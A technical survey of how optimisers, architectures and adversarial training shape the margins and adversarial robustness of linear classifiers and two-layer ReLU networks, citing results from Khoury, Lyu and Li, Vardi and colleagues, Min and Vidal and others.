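Adam, RMSProp and Adagrad are adaptive methods, which give each weight its own step size. They divide each slope by a measure of its past size, so weights with small slopes move about as fast as weights with large ones, which resembles sign gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that full-batch Adam approaches the same limit as sign gradient descent in linear logistic regression, so it also protects best against ℓ1 attacks.

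*Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Khoury, 2020) compares the robustness of adaptive and standard descent methods on a problem from Ashia Wilson and colleagues (2017). The first coordinate of each input is its label, +1 or −1, and the next two are always 1. Each example also has its own block of five coordinates, which are zero for all other examples. A positive example has a 1 in one of its five, and a negative example has a 1 in all five. The learner starts with all weights at zero and minimises squared error on the labels.

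The adaptive methods converge to weights of equal size, positive on the first three coordinates and with the sign of the label on each example's own coordinates. Gradient descent converges to the smallest-ℓ2-norm weights that fit the labels exactly. This solution has nearly all its weight on the first coordinate and a little on everything else.

For a new example, the block coordinates are irrelevant without an attack, because its own block has zero weight and it has zeros in all the others. An attacker can change the training examples' blocks, though. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative training examples, the adaptive weights have ‖w‖₁ proportional to 3 + n₊ + 5n₋. A new positive example has output 3 on the same scale, so its ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is 3/(3 + n₊ + 5n₋), which shrinks as 1/n. Its ℓ2 distance shrinks as 1/√n. For gradient descent the two distances tend to 1/4 and 1. With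 100 training examples of each class, the distance formula gives:

| Method | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive methods | 3 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| Gradient descent | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

(Khoury's printed ℓ2 formula for the adaptive weights is slightly different, because the derivation treats each negative example's five coordinates as one. The rate is the same.)

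Khoury finds the result surprising because one might expect weights with a small ℓ∞ norm to be robust to ℓ∞ attacks. It is less surprising given duality, by which a small ‖w‖∞ protects against ℓ1 attacks. Against ℓ1 attacks, the adaptive weights are three times as robust as those of gradient descent, and on the training points they are optimal among classifiers without a constant b. Every positive training example has ℓ1 length 4, so its ℓ1 distance to the boundary can't exceed 4, and the adaptive weights put every training point at exactly that distance.

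However, a large ℓ1 margin on the training data does not ensure accuracy on new examples. The adaptive weights label every new example positive, so they misclassify every negative one even without an attack. The ideal weights, (1, 0, …, 0), classify everything correctly and give a distance of 1 in all three norms. Neither kind of method finds them here, but coordinate descent with the exponential loss would, because they are the only weights that achieve the largest ℓ∞ margin.

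### Regression and Mahalanobis attacks

Gradient descent did well in Khoury's problem, but its ℓ2 bias can be just as badly matched to an attack. *Robust Linear Regression* (Scetbon and Dohmatob, 2023) studies a model that predicts a number from Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ. The true weights are w₀, and the adversarial risk is the average squared error after the worst change of length r to the input. With unlimited data, gradient descent starts at zero and approaches w₀, and the user can stop it at any point along the way.

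For any r, the best stopping point has at most 1.69 times the smallest possible adversarial risk against ℓ2 attacks, and it is optimal when Σ is the identity. But when attacks are measured in a Mahalanobis norm, √(δᵀBδ) for some positive definite B, every stopping point can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum.

The example has two coordinates, with Σ equal to the identity, B = diag(1/m, m) and w₀ = (1/√m, 1). With m = 100 and r = 1, the attacker can shift the first coordinate by 10 but the second by only 0.1. The true weights are (0.1, 1), so a shift of 10 in the first coordinate changes the prediction by 1. Gradient descent learns both weights at the same rate, so every stopping point has weights in the ratio 0.1 to 1, and the lowest adversarial risk it reaches is about 0.91. The weights (0, 1) ignore the first coordinate and have an adversarial risk of about 0.036, which is 25 times lower.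 The ratio between the two risks grows without limit as m increases.

The remedy is to run gradient descent on B^(1/2)x instead of x. The attacker's norm is Euclidean in these coordinates, so gradient descent with early stopping is again within a factor of 1.69 of the optimum. In the example, the second coordinate now has 10,000 times the variance of the first, so the model learns the second long before it starts to use the first, which is the exposed one. Scetbon and Dohmatob note that the transformation is equivalent to giving each feature its own learning rate. Adaptive methods also change the rates of individual weights, but they set them from past gradients, which contain no information about the attacker.

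### Optimisers in deep networks

None of these theorems covers an ordinary deep network. Khoury trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with five optimisers and averaged their accuracy over a range of attack radii. After ordinary training, no group of methods was consistently more robust. On MNIST, RMSProp was the most robust to ℓ∞ attacks (average accuracy 0.33, compared with 0.22 for stochastic gradient descent), while stochastic gradient descent was the most robust to ℓ2 attacks (0.49, compared with 0.41 for RMSProp). On CIFAR-10, stochastic gradient descent with momentum was the most robust to ℓ∞ attacks and the least robust to ℓ2 attacks.

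The differences are clearer in a later study. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, trained networks on seven datasets and chose the learning rates by accuracy on unattacked validation data. The optimisers reached similar accuracy on normal test data. The researchers then averaged each network's accuracy under Gaussian noise, ℓ2 attacks and ℓ∞ attacks, and stochastic gradient descent came first on all seven datasets. Three of them show the range:

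| Dataset | Stochastic gradient descent | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78% | 66% | 64% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56% | 45% | 48% |
| Caltech101 | 71% | 55% | 53% |

Part of their explanation concerns frequencies in the images. A fine checkerboard pattern has a high frequency, and a gradual change in brightness has a low one. When Ma and colleagues removed more than half of the frequency components from the training images, starting with either the highest-frequency or the weakest ones, the networks stayed accurate on the original test images. So training does little to determine how a network responds to those components. Noise in the lowest frequency band hurt all the networks about equally, but noise in higher bands hurt those trained with Adam and RMSProp more than the others.

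They reproduce the effect in a linear regression with three frequencies, where the data contain nothing at the highest frequency. The gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs, so gradient descent never changes the weight at that frequency. Sign gradient descent takes the sign of the gradient at each pixel, which generally adds some of the missing frequency to the step. In a simulation, sign gradient descent ended with a weight of about 4.3 at that frequency, while gradient descent kept its starting value of 0.02. Both models had almost no error on normal data, but the one trained with sign gradient descent had a 15% higher risk under ℓ2 attacks. This agrees with the linear theory, in which sign gradient descent minimises the wrong norm for an ℓ2 attacker.

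For the deep networks, Ma and colleagues bounded how much the whole network can stretch its input by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch its own. Stochastic gradient descent gave the lowest bound on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, though, the bounds for the three optimisers are within 4% of one another, while the robust accuracies differ by 8 to 10 percentage points, so the bound explains little of the difference there. Neither this comparison nor Khoury's included ℓ1 attacks, the one case in which linear theory favours Adam.

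### Convolution and the Fourier norm

Architecture can change the norm even when the optimiser is the same and the classifier stays linear. A fully connected linear network multiplies the input by several weight matrices in turn, and gradient descent on it still approaches the ℓ2 maximum margin. A convolutional network instead slides a filter along the input. With two layers and no non-linear steps, its output is w₂·(w₁ ⋆ x), where ⋆ is a convolution that wraps around at the ends. This equals w·x with w = w₂ ⋆ w₁, and because the filters are as long as the input, the network can represent every linear classifier.

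The Fourier transform F rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, with one coefficient for the size and phase of each wave. It turns a convolution into a multiplication, so each coefficient of w is the product of one coefficient from each layer. Gradient descent on separable data favours layers with a small total squared length. For a product of size c, two factors of size √c give the smallest sum of squares, 2c. Over all frequencies, the minimum total is 2‖F(w)‖₁. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that, for almost all separable datasets and under some conditions on convergence, gradient descent on the two layers minimises ‖F(w)‖₁ for a given output margin.

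The dual of the Fourier-ℓ1 norm is the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm, the size of the largest Fourier coefficient of a change to the input. Faghri and colleagues conclude that two-layer linear convolutional networks become maximally robust to attacks measured in this norm. In their synthetic test, the network approached the best achievable radius, but slowly. With L layers, the quantity to be minimised is ‖F(w)‖_{2/L}, where F(w) is the Fourier transform of the weights. For L > 2 this is no longer a norm, and the theorem guarantees only a stationary point.

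A wave that runs through the whole input is large in the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm because its length is concentrated in one or two coefficients, whereas a change to a single pixel is small in that norm because it spreads evenly over all frequencies. In d dimensions, a change of ℓ1 length s has no Fourier coefficient larger than s/√d, so the guarantee covers sparse changes well. This contradicts Faghri and colleagues' suggestion that changes to only a few pixels must exceed the protected radius at some frequency.

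To test their result, they designed an attack that works in the Fourier domain:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and take its Fourier transform.
2. Keep the phase of each coefficient and set its size to ε.
3. Transform back and add the result to the input.

One round of the attack finds the worst possible change against a linear classifier, and against a network the attack repeats the steps. The attacker can also confine the change to high or low frequencies by setting a different ε for each frequency. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the unrestricted attack at ε = 8/255 produced changes concentrated on details of the object, whereas the changes from an ℓ∞ attack look like random noise. An attack limited to low frequencies failed at 8/255 and needed 50/255.

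Faghri and colleagues then attacked about two dozen CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. For each model, they recorded the largest ε at which accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. Models trained only to cope with corruptions such as blur did about as well as models adversarially trained in ℓ2 or ℓ∞. At ε = 20/255, the models lost nearly all their accuracy, although the changes to the images were still hard to see.

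The collapse at 20/255 is weaker evidence of norm mismatch than it appears. The transform preserves ℓ2 length, so an attack that changes all 3,072 coefficients by 20/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 4.3, before any clipping to the pixel range. The usual ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. A classifier that withstands the smaller attack could still fail against one more than twice as long, even if both attacks used the same norm.

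## Margins in parameter space and distances in input space

An optimiser that keeps a linear classifier's weights small in some norm also keeps the training points far from the boundary in the dual norm. Non-linear networks have no such pairing. When gradient descent trains one, the margin it increases is the output divided by a power of the norm of all the network's parameters. A network with a larger margin of this kind can be much easier to attack than another network that fits the same data.

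### What gradient descent maximises

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study networks f(θ; x), where θ lists all the parameters. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying every parameter by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^L. Networks with L layers qualify if they use ReLU, the function max(0, z), and have no bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input) after the first layer. Rescaling θ changes no decision, so the output margin needs a denominator:

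γ(θ) = minᵢ yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) / ‖θ‖₂^L.

Lyu and Li define a smoothed version of the parameter-space margin, with log(1/loss) in the numerator. For tiny gradient steps and a loss equal to the sum of exp(−yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ)), they prove that this smoothed margin never falls once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training point is classified correctly.

1. The loss falls at rate g², so log(1/loss) grows at the relative rate g² / (loss × log(1/loss)).
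2. By homogeneity, the product of θ and the negative gradient is at least L × loss × log(1/loss). It is also at most ‖θ‖₂ g, so the relative rate in step 1 is at least Lg/‖θ‖₂.
3. The parameters move at speed g, so ‖θ‖₂^L grows at a relative rate of at most Lg/‖θ‖₂.

The numerator therefore grows at least as fast as the denominator. As the loss goes to zero, the smoothed margin and γ approach the same value.

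Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky proved in 2020 that the direction of θ converges. Lyu and Li show that any limiting direction belongs to a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖₂² subject to yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

At a KKT point, θ is a weighted sum of the gradients of the output margins. The weights λᵢ are nonnegative, and zero for every training point whose output margin exceeds 1. For a linear classifier, only the maximum-margin solution meets these conditions, but a network can meet them with a smaller margin.

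The classifier f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ is homogeneous of order 2. For the training points ±(1, 2) with labels ±1, the parameters u₁ = v₁ = 1 and u₂ = v₂ = 0 form a KKT point with ‖θ‖₂² = 2, so γ = 0.5. Using only the second coordinate, with u₂ = v₂ = 1/√2, gives ‖θ‖₂² = 1 and γ = 1. Gradient descent never reaches this solution if it starts with u₂ = v₂ = 0, because the gradient for u₂ is proportional to v₂ and vice versa, so both stay at zero.

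### From parameters to inputs

A network's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change to the input. Scale θ to length 1, and let β be the Lipschitz constant of the resulting network in ℓ2. Every training point then has an output margin of at least γ, and a change of length r lowers it by at most βr. So each training point's ℓ2 distance to the boundary is at least

γ / β.

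For a two-layer network f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), β is at most the Euclidean norm of the output weights times that of the first-layer weights. The squares of all the parameters sum to 1, so this product is at most ½, and the distance is at least 2γ.

This inequality suggests that training for longer could make a network more robust, and Lyu and Li tested the idea on MNIST. They trained a four-layer convolutional network and saved versions of it between epoch 38 and epoch 10,000, raising the learning rate as the loss fell. All the versions fitted the training set perfectly and scored between 99.1% and 99.3% on test images. The margin, normalised by the product of the layers' norms, grew 21-fold. Under a standard ℓ2 attack, the last version was clearly more robust than the first at larger radii, on both training and test images. At radii below about 0.2, all the versions were almost equally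 robust on test images.

Between epochs 935 and 10,000, the margin grew 2.6-fold, but robust accuracy at some radii improved little or not at all. Lyu and Li suggest that the Lipschitz constant may also have changed. The final training loss was about 10⁻⁸⁸², far lower than ordinary training runs reach.

### The norm that wide networks select

Different parameters can give the same function. For example, multiplying a ReLU neuron's wⱼ and bⱼ by c > 0 and dividing vⱼ by c changes ‖θ‖₂ but not the output. The norm ‖θ‖₂ is smallest when c makes |vⱼ| equal to ‖(wⱼ, bⱼ)‖₂, and the neuron then adds 2|vⱼ| × ‖(wⱼ, bⱼ)‖₂ to ‖θ‖₂². The smallest total of these contributions over all ways of writing a function f as a sum of neurons is a norm on functions, called the variation norm.

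Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, prove that training an infinitely wide two-layer network maximises the margin in this norm, provided the initial neurons point in every direction and training converges. The limit then has the largest possible minᵢ yᵢ f(xᵢ) among all functions with variation norm at most 1. This is a global maximum, which is a stronger guarantee than reaching a KKT point. Chizat and Bach assume convergence rather than prove it, and their proof needs a smooth activation such as the squared ReLU.

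Training only the output layer maximises the margin in a different norm, which sums the squares of the output weights over all the fixed neurons and so favours spreading weight among them. The variation norm sums absolute sizes, as ℓ1 does, so a few neurons can represent the whole function. When the classes depend on only a few hidden directions in the input, the margin in the variation norm can stay large however many other dimensions there are.

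Neither norm measures changes to the input. A small variation norm implies a small Lipschitz constant, but a function with a large variation norm can still be nearly flat around every data point if its neurons act in different regions.

### Nearly orthogonal data

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, exploit this gap. Their data are m points in d dimensions on a sphere of radius √d, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. The inner product of any two points is small compared with d, so the points are nearly orthogonal and about √(2d) apart. No classifier can therefore withstand ℓ2 changes much longer than √d on both classes.

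They first construct a two-layer network that withstands changes of order √d. If no inner product exceeds cd in absolute value, for some c < 1, each training point xⱼ gets its own neuron with

wⱼ = 2xⱼ / ((1 − c)d), bⱼ = −(1 + c)/(1 − c), vⱼ = yⱼ.

The neuron's input is +1 at its own point and at most −1 at every other point. A change to the point of length (1 − c)√d/4 shifts each neuron's input by at most ½, so only the point's own neuron stays on and the decision stays the same.

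Their main theorem concerns the networks that gradient descent approaches. Let p be the largest absolute inner product between two training points, and suppose that m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)) and that each class has at least a fixed share of the points. Then, for every KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network, a single vector

z = η(y₁x₁ + … + y_m x_m)

flips the whole training set. Subtracting z moves every positive point across the boundary, and adding it does the same for every negative point. The sum of m nearly orthogonal vectors of length √d has length about √(md), and η is of order 1/m, so z has length of order √(d/m). If m grows in proportion to d and the inner products stay bounded, the attack has a fixed length, while the best network withstands changes that grow like √d.

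The theorem holds for any width and any initial weights, as long as training reaches a low loss. The direction of z depends only on the data, so the same attack transfers between all these networks. The network with the largest parameter-space margin is also a KKT point, so finding it would not remove the fragility.

### Why the common change works

At a KKT point, the weights of neuron j are

wⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ,

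where sᵢⱼ is the slope of neuron j's ReLU at point i: 1 if the neuron is on, 0 if it is off, and anything in between exactly at the threshold. The bias bⱼ is the same sum without xᵢ. So every neuron's weights combine training points, and neurons with positive vⱼ lean towards the positive points and away from the negative ones.

Suppose an attacker moves a positive point xᵢ to xᵢ − z. The proof has three steps:

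1. Under the theorem's assumptions, every training point has an output margin of exactly 1, so the output starts at 1.
2. The inputs of the positive neurons do not rise. The product of wⱼ with the sum of the yᵢxᵢ is at least |vⱼ| Σᵢ λᵢsᵢⱼ (d − mp), which is not negative because m is small enough.
3. The inputs of the negative neurons do not fall, for the same reason. Some of these neurons may be off at xᵢ, but near-orthogonality limits how far below their thresholds they are. The first part of z brings them up to the threshold, and the rest lowers the output by at least 2.

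The output is then −1 or below. More training points make the attack shorter, because the negative neurons together must respond to every negative point, and z pushes along all those directions at once.

### Three networks for the same points

Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a dataset of d points, where the i-th point is √d in coordinate i and zero elsewhere. The first half are labelled positive and the rest negative. The robust construction gives neuron j the weights 2xⱼ/d and the bias −1. A second network uses weights xⱼ/d and no biases. Both networks output exactly +1 or −1 on the training points, but the second has smaller parameters. A third network has only two neurons. One sums the coordinates belonging to the positive points, the other sums those belonging to the negative points, and each sum is divided by √d.

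For d = 1,000, with each neuron's two layers scaled to make ‖θ‖₂ as small as possible:

| Network | Parameter-space margin γ | Guaranteed ℓ2 distance, 2γ | Actual ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per point, with biases | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 15.8 |
| One neuron per point, no biases | 0.016 | 0.032 | 1.41 |
| One neuron per class, no biases | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Ranking the networks by parameter-space margin reverses their ranking by distance. In the first network, the biases make up about half of ‖θ‖₂², and the output weights that balance them make up nearly all the rest. But the biases keep the other 999 neurons off around each training point. An attacker has to move a point by √d/2, about 15.8, before any of them turns on or the point's own neuron turns off.

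In the second network, the other neurons sit exactly at their thresholds. Raising each of the 500 negative coordinates by 0.126 is a change of length 2.83, and it moves the output at a positive point from +1 to −1. Half that change reaches the boundary. The third network is even less robust, because the attacker can also lower the 500 positive coordinates. Without bias terms, it is a KKT point.

The Lipschitz bound holds in every row, but it is very loose for the first network because β covers the whole input space, including regions where hundreds of neurons are active at once, while the slope near a training point is only 0.063.

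### Clusters and averaged features

The theorem on orthogonal data limits the number of training points and covers only attacks on those points. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, remove both restrictions by assuming that each input comes from one of k Gaussian clusters, each belonging to one class. The cluster means have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, and the training set can be far larger than d.

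They prove that every KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network classifies new examples accurately, so training does not overfit even when the network has many more parameters than examples. They also prove that adding the same small vector to almost any new example flips its classification. This vector has length at most of order √(d/k) and points along the sum of the cluster means, each multiplied by its label. A network with one neuron per cluster withstands changes of length √d/8. If the clusters are tight, even the nearest-neighbour rule withstands changes of order √d.

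The intuition comes from a linear rule with weights (1/d) Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ, where μⱼ is the mean of cluster j. Its output is about 1 in absolute value at every cluster and its weight vector has length about √(k/d), so the boundary is about √(d/k) from each cluster. This rule responds to all k directions at every input, whereas the robust network responds to only one direction near each cluster. The hundred weak coordinates in the earlier linear example made the classifier fragile in a similar way, but there the attack norm and the margin norm differed. Here the attack is measured in ℓ2, and the optimiser favours a small ℓ2 norm of the parameters.

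*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows how gradient descent arrives at such a rule. They fix the output weights of a two-layer ReLU network and train its first layer from small random values, on data whose cluster means are exactly orthogonal. Every positive neuron ends up pointing along the average of the positive cluster means, and every negative neuron along the average of the negative ones, as in the two-neuron network in the table. Robust accuracy is close to zero at a radius of order √(d/k). The result describes the network after a finite number of steps, whereas the KKT theorems describe only the limit.

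If the training labels identify the cluster instead of the class, each neuron aligns with a single cluster mean. Adding up the predicted probabilities of the clusters in each class then gives a classifier that withstands input changes of order √d. The labels alone do not guarantee this robustness. Gradient descent finds a robust network, but Li and colleagues also construct a fragile one that fits the cluster labels.

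### Changing the activation function

Can a network learn separate clusters from class labels alone? Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, propose replacing ReLU(w·x) with

ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖₂^(p−1).

For an input of length 1, this equals ReLU(w·x) multiplied by the (p − 1)-th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. With p = 1 it is the ordinary ReLU. A larger p weakens a neuron's response to inputs that point in a different direction from w. The two-layer network stays homogeneous of order 2.

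When the data are scaled so that the K cluster centres have length 1, the classifier that averages each class's centres fails at an ℓ2 radius of about 1/√K, or 0.32 for ten clusters. The classifier with one neuron per centre and p of at least 2 fails only at about √2/2 ≈ 0.71. No classifier can do much better, because this is half the distance between two centres.

The parameter-space margin explains why p matters. Suppose a class has n centres and the output at each has to be 1. A single neuron along their average makes an angle with cosine 1/√n to each centre, so its |v| × ‖w‖₂ must be n^(p/2). Separate neurons, one for each centre, need a total of n for any p. With 100 centres and an ordinary ReLU (p = 1), the averaging neuron needs 10 and the separate neurons need 100. With p = 3, the averaging neuron needs 1,000, so a preference for small parameters now favours the separate neurons,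 which are the robust solution.

The same change appears early in training, when the weights are small and mostly rotate. A neuron turns towards a sum of the centres of its own class that activate it, each multiplied by its cosine with the neuron to the power p − 1. If a neuron has cosines 0.8 and 0.6 with two centres, then with p = 1 both centres count equally, and the neuron turns towards their average. With p = 2 the multipliers are 0.8 and 0.6, which match the neuron's current direction, so it does not turn. With p = 3 they are 0.64 and 0.36, which favour the nearer centre more than the current direction does, so the neuron turns towards that centre.

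Min and Vidal prove a version of this for the early phase of training, on data that consist of the exact centres. They conjecture that full training ends at the averaging classifier for p = 1 and at the separate one for p of 3 or slightly more. Li and colleagues have since proved the p = 1 (ReLU) half in their own setting, with fixed output weights. The evidence for the other half is experimental. In 1,000 dimensions with ten clusters, the neurons that contributed most were aligned with class averages for p = 1 and with individual centres for p = 3, and the p = 3 network was much more robust.

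### Other optimisers

*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2026) extends the KKT result to every steepest-descent method. The parameter norm in which a method measures its steps replaces ‖θ‖₂ in the margin and in the minimisation problem. The same three-step proof works, with the gradient's length measured in the dual norm. Sign gradient descent therefore moves towards a KKT point of the minimisation problem with the ℓ∞ norm, and coordinate descent towards one with the ℓ1 norm.

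Tsilivis and colleagues name each margin after the dual of the norm that normalises the parameters, so their "ℓ1 margin" is the output divided by a power of ‖θ‖∞. In a linear classifier, this is the ℓ1 distance from an input to the decision boundary. In a network, the dual norm applies to changes in the parameters, so the ℓ1 margin does not measure robustness to ℓ1 attacks on inputs.

In the three-network example, the robust network, the one with biases, also has the smallest margin of the three when the denominator uses the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm of the parameters.

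In experiments on two MNIST digits, gradient descent reached the larger ℓ2 margin and sign gradient descent the larger ℓ1 margin. Adam with default settings behaved like sign gradient descent until the loss fell below about 10⁻⁷, long after accuracy had stopped changing, and only then began to increase the ℓ2 margin. Sign gradient descent is therefore the better guide to a typical Adam run. The experiments measured margins and accuracy but included no attacks, so they leave open which optimiser gives the most robust network.

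### Data size and depth

The KKT result holds for homogeneous networks of any depth, but the fragility theorems cover only two layers. The theorems' conditions on the data are also strict at realistic sizes. For inputs with 3,072 coordinates, as in CIFAR-10, the theorem of Vardi and colleagues allows up to 1,024 exactly orthogonal points but only about eight random points on the sphere. Vardi and colleagues extend it to larger datasets in which only the points with the smallest output margin need to meet the conditions, but nobody can check this before training.

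The cluster theorem of Frei and colleagues allows nine clusters in 3,072 dimensions if the clusters are tight and exactly orthogonal. If the noise has standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, the theorem requires about 1.4 million dimensions for just two clusters. The analysis of feature averaging requires the dimension d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters.

Experiments suggest that the behaviour extends well beyond these limits. Vardi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on randomly labelled random points in d dimensions, with d up to 1,000 and up to d^1.5 points (about 31,600 at d = 1,000). At least 92% of the points had output margins within 10% of the smallest. A single perturbation in the theorem's direction, much shorter than √d, flipped all of these points, and varying the network width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. Li and colleagues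 observed feature averaging with k = 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, far below k¹⁰, which is ten billion.

Evidence from deeper networks is less direct. Li and colleagues split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained 18-layer networks from scratch, some on the two group labels and some on all ten class labels. They tested every network on telling the two groups apart. The networks trained on ten labels were more robust to ℓ2 attacks, and the same held for odd and even digits in MNIST. This fits the theory, but finer labels also give a network more information, which could improve robustness in other ways.

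Min and Vidal also trained two-layer networks to separate odd from even digits. A larger p made the networks more robust and slightly more accurate. However, the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the mechanism in the theory cannot explain the gain. They found that a larger p kept the hidden layer's responses to different images more varied, and they conjecture that this variety explains the extra robustness. The attacks in this test were also measured in ℓ∞, while the theory concerns ℓ2.

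## Adversarial training under one norm

Ordinary training doesn't include attacks, so any robustness it produces is a by-product of the norm it favours. Adversarial training puts the attack norm into the objective, but in linear classifiers this only partly removes the mismatch. The optimiser's own norm still influences the result and can affect how well the classifier withstands attacks on new inputs.

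### The attack as a penalty

Take a linear classifier without a constant b, trained with the exponential loss, and an attacker who can change each training input by up to c. Under the worst attack, a training point contributes exp(−y w·x + c‖w‖_*) instead of exp(−y w·x), where ‖·‖_* is again the dual of the attack norm. The attack term is the same for every point, so it factors out:

adversarial loss = L(w) × exp(c‖w‖_*),

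where L(w) is the ordinary loss. Minimising this product is the same as minimising log L(w) + c‖w‖_*, which is ordinary training with a penalty on the dual norm of the weights.

The effect of the penalty depends on whether c exceeds γ_q, the largest ℓq margin that any linear classifier achieves on the data. Li and colleagues, who defined this threshold, prove that when c is above it, the adversarial loss reaches its minimum at finite weights, which also minimise the ordinary loss plus a penalty λ‖w‖_* for some λ. When c is below it, the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, and the direction in which they grow determines the classifier.

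### The mixed-norm margin

Li and colleagues show that adversarial training keeps gradient descent's preference for a large ℓ2 margin and applies it to the attacked data. For c below γ_q, the direction of the weights converges to the solution of

maximise minᵢ yᵢ w·xᵢ − c‖w‖_* subject to ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1.

They call the solution the maximum mixed-norm margin classifier. Let ρ be the largest value of the objective. Every w of ℓ2 length 1 then has a smallest output margin of at most ρ + c‖w‖_*, and the solution reaches this limit. So the solution maximises

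minᵢ yᵢ w·xᵢ / (ρ‖w‖₂ + c‖w‖_*).

The denominator is a weight norm that mixes the optimiser's ℓ2 norm with the dual of the attack norm. The corresponding margin norm describes an attacker who can make two changes at once, one limited in ℓ2 and one in the attack norm. The classifier withstands any attack-norm change of up to c combined with any ℓ2 change shorter than ρ. If both budgets grow by the same factor, no linear classifier through the origin can withstand the combined attack.

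Li and colleagues give an example with the points (10, 1) in class +1 and (−10, −1) in class −1, and ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.5. Without attacks, gradient descent converges to the ℓ2 maximum-margin solution, with weights along (10, 1). The ℓ∞ maximum-margin solution has weights along (1, 0). Adversarial training starts with both weights at zero, where attacks have no effect, so the first step goes along (10, 1). This makes both weights positive, so the attacker moves the points to (9.5, 0.5) and (−9.5, −0.5). Every later step goes along (9.5, 0.5), and the direction of the weights converges to (19, 1)/√362, which is neither the ℓ2 nor the ℓ∞ solution. The ℓ∞ distance from the points to the boundary is 9.18 for the ℓ2 solution, 9.55 after adversarial training and 10 for the ℓ∞ solution.

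For any two opposite points ±x, ℓ∞ adversarial training moves each coordinate of x towards zero by c, sets coordinates smaller than c in absolute value to zero, and uses the result as the weights. The best classifier for two Gaussian classes with equal noise under ℓ∞ attacks follows the same rule. In the example, a radius of 1 is enough to reach (1, 0), although the data allow a radius of almost 10.

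The earlier data with one strong coordinate and a hundred weak ones, x = y·(1, 0.1, …, 0.1), show how much the radius matters:

| Training radius c (ℓ∞) | Weight on the strong coordinate | Weight on each weak coordinate | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.182 | 1.414 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.244 | 1.351 |
| 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.529 | 1.103 |
| 0.1 or more | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

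Training at the critical radius removes all of the mismatch, but training at half that radius removes little of it. Training against ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.1 multiplies the ℓ∞ distance by 5.5, even though the ordinary classifier already withstands every such attack on these two points. The distance grows because the exponential loss keeps falling as output margins grow, even after all the attacked points are on the correct side. Checking only robust accuracy on the training data would not reveal this benefit.

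The general guarantee is weaker than this example suggests. For an ℓ∞ attack in d dimensions, the mixed-norm solution has an ℓ∞ margin of at least c + ρ/√d. If ρ/√d is small, the classifier may withstand little more than its training radius c. As c approaches γ∞, the solution's ℓ∞ margin approaches the largest possible value.

### Convergence and large steps

If the attack norm is also ℓ2, the penalty c‖w‖₂ equals c for every w of length 1, so adversarial training converges to the same direction as ordinary training. It can converge much faster, because the attack reduces the margin from γ₂ to γ₂ − c. The weights then have to grow longer to reach the same loss, and their direction settles as they grow. Li and colleagues show that if c is close enough to γ₂ for the planned number of steps T, the error in direction shrinks like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/log T in ordinary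 training.

For other attack norms, the speed of convergence depends on the algorithm. *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) proves that for ℓs attacks with s above 1 and at most 2, the gap to the largest mixed-norm margin shrinks at a rate of (log n)/T under gradient descent with normalised steps, where n is the number of training points. Adding a form of momentum improves the rate to (log n)/T². For finite s above 2, the version with momentum achieves (log n)/T. These results do not cover ℓ∞, the most common attack norm in practice.

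Feng and Paudice treat the ℓ∞ case in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*. The proof by Li and colleagues requires step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the number of coordinates, far smaller than anyone uses. Feng and Paudice prove for the logistic loss that gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the same mixed-norm direction. After t steps, the distance between the normalised weights and the limit is at most of order

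(log log t) / log t.

They also show that this rate cannot be improved in general, by giving a two-point dataset on which the distance divided by this expression tends to 1. The expression is still about 0.19 after a million steps, which corresponds to an angle of 11 degrees. A training run of practical length may therefore end far from the mixed-norm solution.

Once c exceeds the size of a weak coordinate, the attack reverses that coordinate's sign, and each training step pushes its weight back towards zero. With a constant step size, the weight overshoots and oscillates around zero. Each oscillation is small, but they add up across coordinates because an ℓ∞ attacker benefits from the sum of all the absolute weights.

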